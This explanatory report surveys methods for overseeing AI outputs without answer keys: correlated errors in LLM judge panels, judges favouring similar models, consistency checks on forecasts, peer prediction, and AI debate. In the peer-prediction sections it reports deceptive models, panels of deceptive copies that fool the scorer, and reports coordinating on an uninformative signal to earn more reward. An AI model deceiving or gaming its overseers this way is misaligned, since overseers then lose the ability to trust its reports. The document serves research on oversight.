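Suppose two LLM judges answer yes-or-no questions about leases, such as whether the tenant can leave early, and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right on 64% of the questions (0.8 × 0.8) and both are wrong on 4% (0.2 × 0.2). They agree on 68%, and when they agree, they are right 94% of the time (64 ÷ 68). If they share every error, they always agree and are still right only 80% of the time.

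| Correlation between their errors | How often they agree | How often they are right when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 86% |
| 1 | 100% | 80% |

Agreement becomes more common as it becomes less informative. An overseer who sees 84% agreement can't tell the pair in the middle row from two independent judges who are each right 91% of the time. The independent pair would be right in 99% of the cases where they agree.

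Disagreement supports a firmer conclusion than agreement does. If two judges disagree on 16% of yes-or-no questions, one of them must be wrong each time, so their average error rate is at least 8%. Likewise, if two models value a warehouse at $8 million and $12 million, at least one of them is off by $2 million or more.

### How similar the mistakes are

Language models' errors are strongly correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

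*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all missed the same 6 of 46 hard science questions. It lists shared misconceptions and faulty questions as possible reasons for the overlap.

The formula for effective sample size, used earlier for sales in the same quarter, also works for a panel of judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. All nine were right on 290 of 1,000 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of items that all nine got wrong would have been less than one. If the nine gave the same wrong answer on each of the 51 items, then 51 of their 341 unanimous verdicts, or about 15%, were wrong.

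Using different judges only partly reduces the errors they share. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels, reports an error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Its 21 judges provided about as much information as 2.6 independent ones. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges provided about as much as 3.5 independent ones, and changing the model family, the prompt style or the training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. Repeating the same model adds very little. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), using five votes from a small model instead of one raised its accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%.

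A panel can still be better than its members, as it was in *SynthAVE*, but not always. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model had the right answer, but nobody could tell which one without an answer key.

A judge that makes the same mistakes as the model it grades will mark those mistakes as correct. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models grade written answers from 39 models without an answer key. They measured similarity by how often two models gave the same answers, beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. The correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the score it received averaged 0.84. After they accounted for the graded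 model's accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

In one case, the judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the test with known answers, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and Llama 51%, so an overseer who relied on that judge would have picked the worse model.

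Goel and colleagues can't show that similarity causes the higher scores, because they had no way to make a model less similar without also changing its abilities. Across 130 models, they found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Using a judge from another company therefore doesn't guarantee that its mistakes will be independent. An overseer needs some cases with known answers to measure how far two models share errors. Even then, a judge that is no more accurate than the model it evaluates can at most halve the number of checks needed.

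### When a score should be withheld

Chang and colleagues built ValueBlindBench to decide which claims about AI-written investment rationales a panel of LLM judges can support before returns are known. Four models wrote 1,000 rationales for cryptocurrency trades. For each one, the model received 60 one-minute price readings, the state of the portfolio and limits on things such as borrowing. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview then scored the rationales from 1 to 5 on six criteria. These three judges had also written three-quarters of the rationales.

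The researchers measured agreement on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect, with partial credit for near misses. They set a rule before the scoring began:

| Average agreement between judges | Permitted claim |
|---|---|
| 0.4 or more | A headline result |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | Only a finding about the judges or the criterion |
| Below 0.2 | No ranking at all |

Overall agreement was 0.72, well above the threshold. It ranged from 0.60 to 0.94 on five criteria but was only 0.20 on the sixth, whether the rationale took account of the portfolio's limits. The overall figure alone would have hidden this low agreement. The rule therefore blocked headline claims about the sixth criterion. The 95% interval ran from 0.18 to 0.23, so the result was close to the level at which the rule would block every claim about it.

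A claim also has to hold when each judge is removed in turn. All three judges ranked Claude Sonnet 4.6 first as a writer. It stayed first without its own votes, but removing them changed the order of the other three writers. A fourth judge from outside the panel scored two of those writers only 0.04 points apart, a gap too small to distinguish from zero, so Chang and colleagues did not rank the lower three.

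Chang and colleagues also planted 100 rationales whose quality they knew. Fifty were long, confident and wrong, and the judges gave these an average of 1.44, compared with 4.35 for the ordinary rationales. The other fifty were correct but no longer than about 60 words. These averaged 1.54, which is 2.81 points below the ordinary rationales, so the judges hardly distinguished a short correct answer from a long wrong one. Dropping the judge from the same family as the writer made no difference, so the whole panel shared the fault. Because of this penalty on short answers, Chang and colleagues made only a qualified claim that Claude ranked first.

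They attribute the penalty to a threshold near 60 words, but length alone can't explain it. Of Gemini's 250 ordinary rationales, 211 were also below that threshold, compared with only 7 of GPT-5.5's, yet the two models' average scores were within 0.01 points of each other. A penalty of 2.81 points on 84% of Gemini's rationales would have lowered its average by more than 2 points. Something else about the planted answers must have lowered their scores.

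The sixth criterion's vague wording caused part of the problem. The researchers rewrote it to require explicit arithmetic on cash, position size and borrowing, then had GPT-5.5 rescore 120 rationales. The average score fell by 0.42 points, and Qwen3 replaced Claude in first place. The researchers did not test whether the new wording made the three judges agree more.

The study did not compare scores with investment returns, so a claim that passes every test is a stable opinion of the panel but may still be wrong about which rationales would make money. The rule is easy to adapt to property. An overseer could mix valuations with a known error, such as a rent counted twice, into those the judges review, and withhold all of the judges' scores if they miss too many of the errors.

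### Checking probabilities against logic

If an AI gives an event a 60% chance and its negation a 50% chance, the overseer knows immediately that at least one estimate is too high by at least 5 percentage points, because the true probabilities add up to 100%. The AI would also lose money if it bet on these estimates. If it paid $0.60 for a ticket worth $1 if the event happens and $0.50 for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't, it would spend $1.10 and get back $1 whatever happened, a loss of $0.10.

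Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested models on ten rules of this kind, including these four:

| Check | Rule |
|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of the same question get the same probability |
| Consequence | If A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B) |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) |

They measured each violation by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecaster. If *p* is the probability given to the event and *q* the one given to its negation, that profit is

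−2 ln(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*)).

For 0.6 and 0.5 this comes to about 0.01, which they used as the threshold for failing. The probabilities 0.89 and 0.01 also add up to a number 0.10 away from 1, but their violation is nearly six times as large, because confusing a 1% chance with an 11% one is a worse mistake for a bettor than confusing 50% with 60%.

OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed the negation check on 58% of question pairs from forecasting platforms and 52% of those from news articles. Newer models forecast much better and may also be more consistent, so these rates may not apply to them.

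Paleka and colleagues also tested whether consistency predicts accuracy. Once the questions had resolved, they compared each forecaster's consistency violations with its Brier score (lower is better for both). For the conditional check, the correlation was 0.92 on the platform questions and 0.71 on the news questions. For negation it was 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions the forecasters that did better on this check tended to be less accurate. For all ten checks together it was 0.62 and 0.49. A standard test of general knowledge predicted accuracy almost as well, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.38, which suggests that much of the link arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. The study also covered only a few forecasters.

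Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's probabilities until a trader could no longer profit from inconsistencies on a given check. This made the model more consistent on that check, but did not reliably make it more consistent on other checks or more accurate. A forecaster that always says 50% passes the negation and paraphrase checks without knowing anything about the events. It fails the conditional check, which requires P(A) × P(B given A) to equal P(A and B), because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5. This may partly explain why the conditional check was more informative.

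Even a forecaster that passes all ten checks can be badly wrong. The model in the previous section that estimated a 1% monthly risk at 2% was perfectly consistent, but its ten-year forecast was 21 points too high. An AI that gives a building the same value in dollars and euros, and under two different descriptions, may still overvalue every building by 20%.

Paleka and colleagues also published 3,000 consistency checks for long-range forecasts, on questions that resolve by 2028. If researchers keep the models' answers, they can eventually see whether the more consistent models were also more accurate over several years.

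### Rewarding reports that predict other reports

*Peer prediction* is a way to pay people for honest reports when nobody can verify them. According to *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (2024), Miller and colleagues proposed the first version in 2005. It scores a report by how well it predicts what another person, the peer, will report. In a common form, the score is

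ln P(peer's report given own report) − ln P(peer's report).

Suppose two inspectors examine the same roofs separately. One roof in five is bad, and each inspector judges a roof correctly 90% of the time. Each therefore reports "bad" for 26% of roofs (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1). But if the first inspector honestly reports "bad", the chance that the second will do the same rises to 65%. The scores for the first inspector are:

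| Own report | Peer reports "bad" | Peer reports "good" |
|---|---|---|
| "Bad" | +0.92 | −0.76 |
| "Good" | −0.76 | +0.17 |

An inspector who has seen a bad roof expects 0.65 × 0.92 − 0.35 × 0.76, or about 0.34, for reporting it and −0.44 for calling the roof good. Each inspector does better by being honest as long as the other is honest. Game theorists call this an *equilibrium*, meaning that nobody gains by being the only one to change strategy.

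Honest reporting isn't the only equilibrium. If both inspectors report "bad" for every roof without inspecting any, each earns 0.92 every time, compared with an average of 0.13 when both are honest. An equilibrium like this is *uninformative*, because the reports contain no information about the roofs.

Later versions try to prevent this by calculating the probabilities from how people actually report. If everyone always reports "bad", a report of "bad" doesn't help predict anyone else's report, so it scores zero. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, give conditions under which no other equilibrium gives participants higher scores than the honest one. These conditions require all participants to start with the same beliefs about how the answers are related. They also prove that when beliefs differ, honesty is nearly the best strategy for each participant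 if the pool of participants is large and varied enough.

However, *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) shows that such guarantees depend on everyone having only one piece of information about each item. Suppose 26% of the buildings date from before 1960, which anyone can see from the street, and both inspectors report "bad" for exactly those. Each report then predicts the other perfectly and earns an average of 0.57, more than four times the honest reward, although a building's age may reveal nothing about its roof. The paper proves that no scheme based only on the reports can rule this out in every setting unless its designer already knows how the honest reports are related.

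Their remedy is to obtain a trusted report on a random share of items, reward agreement with it, and pay a fixed amount for the rest. They prove that this needs fewer trusted reports than combining the same checks with any of the peer-prediction schemes they examined. The rewards may have to be large. An inspector who always writes "good" is right on 80% of the roofs, and a careful one is right on 90%. If being careful takes $20 worth of effort per roof and the overseer checks one roof in ten, the reward for matching a trusted report must be at least $2,000 ($20 ÷ (0.1 chance of a check × 0.1 gain in accuracy)), assuming the trusted reports are always right.

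AI models could coordinate in the same way without intending to, for example by all relying on last year's sales.

### Peer prediction with language models

A small language model reads one model's answer and estimates how likely another model's answer is. The first model scores well if its answer makes the other model's answer easier to predict. Qiu and colleagues tested this method on 37,079 questions from 85 fields, using the known correct answers only to measure accuracy.

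In one experiment, researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. Training it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores then recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the model that calculated the scores had only 135 million parameters. Training on scores from an LLM judge about 50 times the size of that small model was less effective. In another experiment, LLM judges did worse than guessing at spotting deception by models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction worked well with size differences of more than 100 times.

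The method failed when too many participants were deceptive. In a test with four copies of a model, a 7-billion-parameter predictor scored deceptive answers higher than honest ones once two or more copies were deceptive, though a much smaller predictor did better.

Results also varied by subject. The correlation between peer-prediction scores and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where an overseer would have done better to prefer the lower scores. Qiu and colleagues suggest that participants' starting beliefs differ less in technical subjects. They did not test valuations or forecasts, and without known answers an overseer can't tell whether the correlation for those would be closer to the one for mathematics or the one for general knowledge.

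### Letting two AIs argue

In a *debate*, two AIs defend opposite answers and a less capable judge chooses between them. The method depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate with 507 people and several AI models as judges.

Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known developments in science and technology, such as early supersonic aircraft. One defended a true statement and the other a false one, with three turns of up to 100 words each. The judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate. About half the people began with a mistaken view of the topic.

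| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after it |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma-3-4B were statistically significant. People who questioned a single AI adviser, randomly assigned to argue the true or the false side, did not improve (51.3% before, 48.8% after). This favors debate, but people who judged debates still had a low final score. Their percentages match 38 correct answers from 92 judges before the debates and 53 after, so the 95% interval for the final 57.6% is about 47% to 68%. The debates clearly moved judges toward the right answers, but their final accuracy may have been no better than chance.

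Combining people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised the final score to 65.3%. Discussion among the human judges after the debate added nothing. With AI judges, discussion sometimes did harm, because outvoted judges tended to give in. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, outvoted judges who had been right switched their answer 16.5% of the time, while those who had been wrong switched 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, outvoted judges switched 11.1% of the time when they had been right and 27.8% when they had been wrong. An overseer who uses a panel should therefore record each judge's vote before any discussion.

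The results for AI judges may depend on how the debate is set up. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is more favorable to debate, and it uses the second AI as a critic that checks the answer and does not have to argue for a false one.

Human judges can also trust an AI too much when they try to check it. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave freelancers GPT-4's answers to questions on law, surgery and an invented language, and time to research them online. Afterwards, the freelancers were more confident in the answers, even the wrong ones. In an earlier experiment, people who consulted an AI were right 69% of the time, while the AI alone was right 75%. Showing them arguments for both sides raised their score to 73%, still no better than accepting the AI's answers.

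A debate between two AIs about a building's value is most useful when it reveals a fact the overseer can check. For example, if one AI points out that the main tenant can leave next year, the overseer can confirm this in the lease and reject a valuation that assumes ten more years of rent. But when the AIs disagree about what return buyers will demand, the overseer has nothing to look up and may side with whichever AI argues better.

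### Questions with no single answer

The checks so far assume that a right answer exists, even if nobody can see it. For some questions, such as whether a comment is toxic or a scientific paper is novel, informed people can reasonably disagree, and one person may find two answers equally defensible.

Suppose 40% of reviewers think a paper is clearly novel, 30% think it clearly isn't, and 30% think either answer is reasonable. If everyone must choose, 70% will call the paper novel if the last group all lean toward "yes", but only 40% will if they all lean toward "no". The same opinions can therefore produce a majority either way.

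Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, prove that the original opinions can't be recovered from such forced choices alone. They compared eight commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks. Choosing a judge by its agreement with people's forced choices, the usual method, sometimes led to one that performed 30% worse than the best available. On a toxicity task, this method ranked the best judge seventh of eight.

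Their solution is to let raters mark every answer they consider reasonable and leave the final decision to whoever uses the ratings. A children's website might remove any comment that is toxic on some reasonable reading, while a political forum might remove only those that are toxic on every reasonable reading.

When experts disagree on some questions, an average score can also hide poor performance on the questions with clear answers. Suppose 95% of experts agree on each question in one half of a test, and 55% agree on each question in the other half. One AI matches the majority on 95% of the clear questions and 50% of the divided ones. Another matches it on 85% of the clear questions and 60% of the divided ones. Both score 72.5% overall, but the second departs from the majority three times as often on the clear questions. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting separate results for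 different levels of expert agreement, especially when the overall score is below 80%.

An overseer can also replace the question with one whose answer can be checked. Instead of asking the AI whether a paper is novel, the overseer can ask what share of specialists would call it novel, then poll a random sample of them. If 30 of 50 say yes, the true share is probably between 46% and 74%, so the overseer would need polls on many papers to judge the AI's estimates. Even then, the polls would test only how well the AI predicts specialists' opinions, and the specialists may be wrong about which papers are novel.
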